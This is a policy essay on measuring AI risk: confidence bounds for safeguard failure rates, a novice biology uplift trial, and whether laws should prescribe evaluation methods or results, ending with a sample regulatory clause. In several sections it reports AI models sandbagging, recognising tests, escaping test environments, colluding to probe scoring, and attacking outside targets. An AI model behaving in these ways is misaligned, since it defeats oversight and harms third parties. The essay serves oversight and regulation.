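Tests of safeguards often aim for a different result, in which no attack succeeds. Suppose evaluators make 300 independent attempts to get a harmful answer and fail every time. If the true failure rate of the safeguards were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The evaluators can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. More generally, with n attempts and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the rate is

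1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If no attack gets through, ten attempts give a bound of 26% and 3,000 give a bound of 0.1%. If one of the 300 attacks gets through, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and the evaluators need about 470 attempts in total, with no other attack getting through, to bring it back to 1%.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble real attacks. Three hundred rewordings of the same trick are closer to one independent attempt than to 300. Even a correct bound may allow a lot of harm. If skilled people make 10,000 attempts a year and the failure rate is just under 1%, almost 100 will succeed.

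### From test scores to harm

The most direct way to measure whether a model helps people do something dangerous is to compare people who can use it with people who can't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The models had no safety classifiers to limit the help they gave.

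The trial's main measure was completion of the three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%) achieved. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore found no significant effect, but its result is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

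The interval is wide because few people succeeded in either group. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A new trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

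Other measures were more favourable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, with the largest gap in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

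By then, AI models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Those tests may leave out the manual and visual skills of laboratory work, and participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. If so, the written tests exaggerate the danger. The novices may also have been poor at getting useful information from the models, as 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. If so, the trial understates what a more practised user could do.

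A trial like this measures something close to harm and gives a result in a clear unit, but it is slow. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the eight weeks, and the researchers made them available to the AI group, so the models being tested changed before the trial ended. The results appeared in February 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using them to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

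### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can work out from the task and its environment that it is probably being evaluated. METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol but didn't report how often it occurred. Evaluators can count how often a model writes that it may be in a test. This count is best treated as a minimum, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. The count also doesn't show whether recognising the test changed the model's behaviour.

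When a model recognizes that it is being tested, the effect on the results depends on whether the test measures tendencies or ability. In a test of tendencies, a model that avoids attacking a network because it suspects a test may behave worse in ordinary use. In a test of ability, the main danger is deliberate underperformance, which Astra proved able to do. A model can hide a skill but cannot easily fake one without cheating, so breaking into 40 practice networks is strong evidence of ability, while breaking into none is much weaker evidence of inability.

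METR makes a related point about good results. It took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, since they might have learned to evade detection. Telling the two cases apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release does not provide. (METR's own position illustrates the difficulty of independent checks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.)

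### What repeats well

Like AI evaluations, emission measurements can be very uncertain, as the French comparisons of carbon monoxide readings at low concentrations showed, but the law still sets limits. In some respects, AI models are easier to measure than chimneys. An evaluator can run an unchanged model a thousand times from the same starting point, whereas flue gas varies from one measurement to the next. Scoring can also be unambiguous, as in the many hacking tasks where the evaluator only has to check whether the model retrieved a hidden piece of text.

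Some results are stable under fixed conditions. With AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest hacking tasks on every attempt, and Mythos Preview solved all six. Before these two models, AISI had estimated that the time horizon for hacking was doubling every 4.7 months. Leaving out any one of the earlier models kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. FrontierMath's rankings stayed broadly the same after more than two fifths of its problems were corrected. Comparisons between models therefore seem more reliable than the absolute scores, which a legal limit would depend on.

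Errors in AI evaluations also do not cancel out over many measurements, unlike random errors in a gas reading. A small budget, a weak harness, a faulty answer key and deliberate underperformance all lower a score however many times the test is repeated, while cheating can raise it.

Evaluators have begun to agree on remedies. NIST's draft guidance and the advice from NAAIMES are meant to encourage common practice, and AISI is sharing its findings with partners in other countries. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores at several computing budgets, stating every choice in the test procedure, and comparing models only at the same budget. ARC Prize will publish results for both of its harnesses, clearly labelled. AISI is also working on "minimum informative budgets", which means raising the budget until a model stops reaching harder tasks.

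Such rules correspond to reference conditions for emissions. Several teams would have to apply them separately to the same model to find out how well they work, much as the French laboratories measured the same gas. A regulator could allow for the spread if four teams reported 33, 35, 36 and 38 of the 50 practice networks, but the rules would need more work if the teams reported 5, 20, 35 and 45.

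### The quantities closest to supporting a level

The failure rate of safeguards comes closest to an emission level, provided it is measured against a fixed set of attacks. Evaluators can automate the attacks, run thousands of them, and calculate how many they need from the limit they want to verify. They still lack an agreed set of attacks and a consistent way to judge whether an answer is harmful.

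Some aspects of test quality are already easy to quantify. A rule could require 59 attempts at each task, enough to detect any success rate above 5% with 95% confidence. It could also cap the width of the confidence interval, or require evaluators to raise the token budget until the score levels off. The probability that an evaluation as a whole exposes a dangerous ability is much harder to establish, because someone first has to build models with known hidden abilities and show that they resemble real ones.

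The effect on human users is the measure closest to harm, but it is the least able to support a performance level. An interval from 0.24 to 2.62 is too wide to show whether a model meets any reasonable limit. Estimates of total risk also need this effect as an input.

Capability scores depend too much on test conditions to serve as a ceiling, but they can work as a trigger for stronger safeguards if the trigger is set well below the measured value. GPT-5.6 Sol would have exceeded a 4-hour trigger under all three of METR's ways of counting cheating, even at the lower ends of the two intervals METR gave. Whether it exceeded a 20-hour trigger would have depended on how cheating was counted.

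## Whether AI mandates should prescribe evaluation methods or results

Lawmakers have to choose between prescribing methods and prescribing results while the measurements are still this uneven, and so far they have mostly put the choice off. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act and NIST's risk management framework both explain why developers should evaluate their models but give little guidance on how to do it or how much testing is enough. That may soon change, because legislators in Congress and California are considering rules that would require outside testing.

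### The case for prescribing results

The case for prescribing results rests on four premises:

1. Lawmakers can state an acceptable result.
2. Evaluators can measure it at reasonable cost.
3. Developers know the best means of achieving it.
4. Developers cannot easily game the test.

If all four conditions hold, a law can set the required result and let developers choose the method, as a permit does for plant operators when it limits NOx emissions.

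Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, comes closest to defending this position. It supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, because the bill sets one public standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and doesn't prescribe a testing method. Competing verification organisations would develop their own methods under licence, and the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work failed in practice. But the bill isn't purely about results, since developers would also have to write risk plans and report safety incidents, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that one of the bill's two sponsors was reworking the text to add more duties of this kind.

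Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. Coglianese and Lazer would draw the opposite conclusion from the first point, since their theory counts difficulty in measuring results against a performance rule. Revoking licences after failures has another weakness, because catastrophes are so rare that a careless verifier could keep a clean record for years.

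**Can lawmakers state an acceptable result?** "Adequate mitigation" is about as vague as the objectives in New Zealand's Building Act 1991. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a federal bill, drafted by Anthropic, that is more precise about severity. The government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent and could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in losses. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, and the judge would still have to decide how likely such an event must be to count as "foreseeable", such as one in 100 or one in 10,000.

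Lawmakers can state narrower results exactly, for example that no more than 2% of a given set of attacks may get past a model's safeguards. Whether 2% is acceptable is a value judgement, but what the rule requires is clear.

**Can evaluators measure it at reasonable cost?** Automated attacks on safeguards are fairly cheap, whereas trials with human novices take months. Cost also depends on how much access evaluators have to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) distinguishes three levels of access, which range from only sending requests to the model, with minimal information about it, to examining its internal workings, with comprehensive information. At the lowest level, evaluators may not be able to tell whether a model is unable to do a task or is refusing to do it.

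Many results have no agreed measurement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this objection to OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law. The blueprint's severe-risk evaluations, comparable reports and third-party audits depend on methods that do not yet exist, so its duties form a sequence whose early steps are missing.

For safeguards, the most convincing premise is that developers know the best means of achieving a result. A developer can see which attacks get through, which filters annoy customers and what each fix costs. Schuett and colleagues extend the argument to evaluations, especially elicitation. They argue that companies have the best technical staff and inside knowledge of what works on their own models, and that the best approach can differ between models.

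A developer who knows how to bring out a model's hacking ability may prefer not to. The operator of a power station also knows its own emissions monitor well, but EU law still doesn't let it choose the calibration method. The developer's knowledge is a good reason to make it give its best test harness and prompts to outside evaluators, but not to let it decide how thoroughly to test the model.

Developers could game a known test by training a model to pass it, and the model could deliberately underperform. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, identify a simpler way to evade a rule. If a law applies only to models with certain dangerous properties, they argue, developers have a reason to avoid investigating those properties. A legal ceiling on a capability would create the same incentive. The obvious remedy is to require developers to investigate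 with a stated amount of effort, which is a rule about method. A rule about results therefore needs a rule about methods to work, at least when the developer does the testing.

The premises hold reasonably well for the failure rate of safeguards, but much less well for capabilities or total risk. Where they hold, failing the test must also have consequences. Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a release gate, where regulators could respond to a bad result by requiring more tests, more safeguards or further training before the model goes on sale.

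### The case for prescribing methods

A prescribed method makes results comparable. AISI and its counterparts in other countries have been working out what evaluators must keep the same, from the settings a model runs under to the criteria for scoring its answers. Hatheway gives the example of drug regulation, where companies run the clinical trials but the Food and Drug Administration sets the framework. A protocol of this kind would have specified in advance how METR should count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. That choice changed the model's estimated time horizon from 11 hours to more than 270.

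Inspectors can also check compliance with a method more easily than they can judge whether an evaluation was "adequate". They can count the attempts, read the logs and confirm that the evaluators used the required token budget. These checks don't prove that the evaluation was good, but they reduce disputes about compliance.

The third advantage is a minimum standard for testing. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, worries that companies may test their models only to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. It also cites Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. He and his colleagues concluded that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only to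 satisfy the law.

A legal minimum could improve some developers' tests and weaken others'. Suppose that, without any law, one developer would spend two days on a hacking test and another would spend six weeks. A three-week minimum improves the first developer's test but may tempt the second to stop early. Whether the minimum helps overall depends on how many developers are like the first, and nobody seems to have measured that. Keeping the Code of Practice's requirement for open-ended testing alongside the fixed protocol would at least still give developers a reason to look further.

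### Tests that wear out

The main objection to prescribed methods is that they become obsolete. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* suggests that regulators have held back from prescribing them because evaluation changes quickly and depends on how each system is built.

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, shows how quickly a test can become too easy for the strongest models. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in a September 2026 article, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that the best score at the test's launch in July 2025 was about 5%, or two or three of the original 50 problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning that its scores could no longer be used to distinguish the strongest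 models.

The two scores aren't strictly comparable because Epoch AI corrected the problems in between, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if errors had made half of the original problems unsolvable, a model as strong as Astra would have scored nearly 50% on the original set, about ten times the 2025 figure. A law that prescribed this test in July 2025 would have needed replacing after fourteen months, whereas the EU aims to review its BAT reference documents every eight years.

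A saturated test of a dangerous ability would still show that a model has the ability, which is enough to trigger stronger safeguards. But it couldn't show whether the next model is more dangerous than the last.

The other objection is that developers could train to the test. A developer could block only the jailbreaks on a published list, or get a low score on a published capability test by training the model to fail those tasks while it keeps the underlying skill.

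Versioned protocols are one way to keep mandated evaluation methods from going out of date. The statute would name the quantity to measure and the body responsible. The regulator would publish the protocol separately in numbered versions, each with an expiry date, so the legislature would not have to amend the law for every new token budget. For a few months, laboratories would run the old and new versions on the same models, so that a score of 30 on one could be related to, for example, a score of 18 on the other.

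The regulator or an independent body could hold the test questions so that companies can't train their models on them. The forum post *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that AI companies submit their internal tests to third parties, who would run them on every company's models and publish only the results. It cites Euro NCAP, which has given new cars independent crash-test ratings since 1997. The Canadian government's ISED post *What information should AI evaluators share?* also accepts withholding details if releasing them would spoil a test or help someone misuse a model.

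Keeping test questions secret prevents outsiders from finding faults in them. The regulator could limit the damage by having a second team check each test before use and by publishing retired questions, except those that would help an attacker. Both replies also require a regulator with its own technical staff, which is why Schuett and colleagues call for building up that capacity urgently.

### Safe conditions for dangerous tests

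The incidents of 2026 are a separate reason to prescribe methods. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking ability. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation scored answers.

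Anthropic had similar failures. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reported in July that the models had breached the organizations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious package in a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. By November, the California governor's office had counted dozens of incidents of models escaping test environments and exploiting weaknesses on outside platforms, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

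The usual argument against prescribing methods is weak here because the people at risk have no part in the test, a mistake can do immediate damage, and the basic precautions are known. A mandate could require testers to use only targets they own, give the test network no route to the internet, have someone with the power to stop the run watch it, and report any escape to the authorities.

A list of precautions isn't enough on its own. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on the internet addresses it could look up and sent questions to an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The technique rule should therefore also include a small performance test, in which testers try to break out of the environment themselves before each major run.

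Full simulation is somewhat less realistic, but it can still be informative. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* describes an AISI exercise in which a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Because the whole environment was simulated, AISI learned this without harming anyone. Unsafe testing also leads to less testing. In August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations.

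### The case for regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would mainly regulate the company rather than the model. (Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office.) Their rules would apply to any developer that spent more than, say, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. They take no position on how strict the rules should be, but mention options ranging from regular disclosure to supervision as close as that of nuclear power plants.

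They argue that some dangers don't belong to any one model. Suppose a company has a highly capable agent with no dangerous biological data, and a weaker model trained on such data. Each may pass a test alone, but the two together could be dangerous. Other examples are a stolen research secret and an employee who sabotages the safety systems. Testing a single model would miss all of these, but a duty on the company to manage its risks could cover them.

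*Management-Based Regulation* also supports this approach, since results are costly to measure and the technology changes quickly. A common objection is that a company that writes its own rules can rewrite them. Anthropic once pledged in its scaling policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

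The change has some justification, because a pause by one company may achieve little if a less careful rival carries on. But if the law had only required Anthropic to follow its own policy, the company would have complied on both 23 and 25 February. Such a law is of limited use when a company can easily change its policy.

Supporters of management rules reply that outsiders should do the checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for third-party assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices, and covers whole AI systems as well as models. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article by the campaign group Secure AI Now, quotes METR's similar conclusion that frequent, independent risk assessment is among the most valuable steps developers could take. METR does such assessments itself, so it isn't neutral, though few organisations know the work as well.

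Developers have also moved in this direction. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) accepts that transparency alone is not enough and says that complying with a federal regime should not give companies immunity under state law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body to develop benchmarks for AI risks.

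One problem with audits is that the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her they had to be careful because they wanted companies to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking for full editorial control and the same access as a company's own safety staff.

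California's new laws partly address this. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits needed for compliance with state law, and they may not evaluate their own earlier work, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. But both laws leave audits voluntary. In November, a panel of four experts appointed by Governor Newsom recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing against them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the panel wants the state to license auditors and consider assigning their evaluations, so that they would gain nothing by being lenient with a company.

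An independent auditor still needs something to audit against. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including that they have considered all the important threats, that the test tasks resemble the real danger, and that elicitation was adequate. A developer would have to explain why success on the fifty practice networks predicts success against a hospital or a bank, and an auditor could challenge that explanation. This exposes weak reasoning, but auditors could still disagree about whether a justification is good enough.

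### A combination on the emissions model

EU emissions law suggests a way to divide the work. It prescribes measurement and reporting, leaves operators to choose how they reduce pollution, and reserves binding performance levels for processes that are similar enough and have robust data. Applied to AI, the same division would look roughly like this:

| Part of the mandate | What the law would fix | What developers could choose | Status |
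|---|---|---|---|
| Test conditions | Isolation, supervision, reporting of escapes | Extra precautions | Binding |
| Measurement | Access, minimum attempts and token budget, scoring | Further tests and stronger elicitation | Binding, in versions |
| Reporting | Methods, results, uncertainty and assumptions | Additional information | Binding |
| Safeguards | Nothing | Refusal training, filters, access limits | Free |
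| Safeguard failure rate, where data are robust | A level | How to meet it | Binding |
| Other results | Levels for comparison | How to respond, with reasons | Indicative |

Schuett and colleagues would accept much of this. They think reporting duties can already be specific, because the relevant categories of information are fairly clear and companies have commercial reasons to withhold that information. There is still disagreement about the details, and participants at a meeting described by AISI did not settle how flexible a standard report should be, given the variety of evaluations.

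Schuett and colleagues are more cautious about measurement. In 2024 they recommended keeping evaluation duties abstract, even in voluntary standards, because best practices did not exist and developers knew most about elicitation. They also expected rules to become more specific as practice matured and regulators gained expertise. NIST's draft, the advice from NAAIMES and AISI's own testing suggest this has begun, although NAAIMES mainly covers existing automated capability tests, which are the easier part.

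A sensible compromise is to prescribe what doesn't depend on knowledge of a particular model. A regulator can require a minimum number of attempts, a token budget and a full record of failures without knowing the best prompt for Astra. The developer would have to supply its best elicitation methods, and outside evaluators could add their own. Schuett and colleagues also mention that US nuclear regulation moved from concrete rules towards principles, so regulation doesn't always become more detailed over time.

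Companies may ignore indicative levels, so the levels will have no effect unless companies have a duty to explain results that fall short of them. A company whose model helps novices with a dangerous task much more than other developers' models do should have to say publicly what it is doing about that.

### An illustrative clause

The US government intervened over a safeguard failure before it had an agreed way to rate such failures. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for all customers the next day, according to the Miami Herald. Awesome Capital's *WH, Anthropic said to draft AI security standards* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says that officials then sought a common method for assessing jailbreaks, which could help determine how severe an incident is and when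 the government should step in.

A clause on safeguard failure might read as follows. All its figures are invented.

> 1. A provider shall keep the safeguard failure rate of each publicly available model at or below 2% for requests for help with cyberattacks.
> 2. The safeguard failure rate is the share of attacks that obtain at least one harmful answer in ten tries.
> 3. An accredited laboratory shall test the model as customers receive it. It shall draw the attacks at random from a reserve that the regulator keeps secret from providers, and allow up to 100,000 tokens for each try. Two graders shall judge the answers by the regulator's published criteria, and a third shall settle disagreements.
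> 4. The provider shall fix the number of attacks, at least 600, before testing begins. It complies if the upper limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is at most 2%.
> 5. The laboratory shall also report how many of 1,000 legitimate reference requests the model refuses.
> 6. The regulator shall review the level, the reserve and the grading criteria every six months. The level becomes indicative on 1 January 2029 unless the regulator renews it.

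The clause prescribes the measurement in detail and leaves the choice of safeguards entirely to the provider. It counts attacks instead of individual tries because a real attacker can try again. The test uses at most 600 million tokens, no more than six full-length attempts at AISI's simulated company network would use, so cost shouldn't be a serious obstacle.

A provider that runs 600 attacks may have at most 6 failures under the binomial method used for clean records. This is demanding, since a model with a true failure rate of 1%, half the limit, would pass only about 61% of the time, while one with a rate of 0.5% would pass about 97% of the time. If the law instead resolved uncertainty in providers' favour, as EU law does for power stations, up to 18 failures would be allowed. The strict version seems fair because a provider can pay for a larger test. With 2,400 attacks, it may have 36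 failures, and a model with a true rate of 1% would pass about 99% of the time. Fixing the number of attacks beforehand prevents a provider from adding more until the model passes by chance.

### Objections to the clause

Someone has to choose the 2% level. The California panel would have the state set the baseline, Hassabis would leave the benchmarks to a standards body, and a procedure copied from the EU would begin with data from the providers. Providers who know their data will determine their limits have a reason to make good performance look difficult. The legislature could reduce this problem by naming the criteria for the level and requiring the regulator to publish its reasons, but choosing the level would still require a value judgement.

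Whoever compiles the reserve also strongly influences how strict the limit is. If the regulator replaces a third of the attacks with harder ones, a model's failure rate might rise from 1% to 3% even though the model hasn't changed. Running the old and new reserves on the same models would measure the change in difficulty, and the regulator could then adjust the limit or admit that it had tightened the rule.

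Deriving a range from good performers is harder still, since Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of US frontier developers at only five to ten. If five developers had failure rates of 0.4%, 0.7%, 1.5%, 4% and 9%, a range based on the best three would have an upper end of 1.5%. If the company at 0.7% then left the market, the upper end would jump to 4%. Removing the names also wouldn't protect business secrets in such a small group. The regulator could collect results from several models per company over two or three years, but a company's successive models share the same safety team and many of the same safeguards, so they aren't independent evidence. Until the regulator has those results, the 2% level should probably be indicative.

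Adaptive attackers are a more basic problem. The laboratory's random draws support a conclusion only about the reserve, and real attackers aren't limited to it. Even if a model scored 0%, a specialist could study its refusals for three weeks and find a jailbreak that works every time. The mandate could add a second test in which skilled teams attack the model for a fixed number of hours and record how long they need to find a reliable jailbreak. If three teams needed 20, 90 and 400 hours, the figures would be useful but too scattered for a binding limit. Every successful attack could be added to the next version of the reserve, but the official test would still lag behind new attacks.

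The clause does not work at all for the most severe harms. Few people would accept a 2% failure rate for help with a biological weapon. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 test attacks, none of which succeeds, and no regulator is likely to collect that many different ones. Even a verified rate that low could be too high if one success might kill thousands of people.

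The US Clean Air Act's fallback to prescribed techniques is the better precedent here. A regulator could require developers to restrict the most dangerous biological functions to vetted users, secure the weights against theft and keep a tested means of shutting the model down. It would also need to accept alternatives that protect equally well. A developer proposing an alternative would have difficulty proving that it does, as the demolition contractor would with the new foam, because nobody can safely measure the result in the field.
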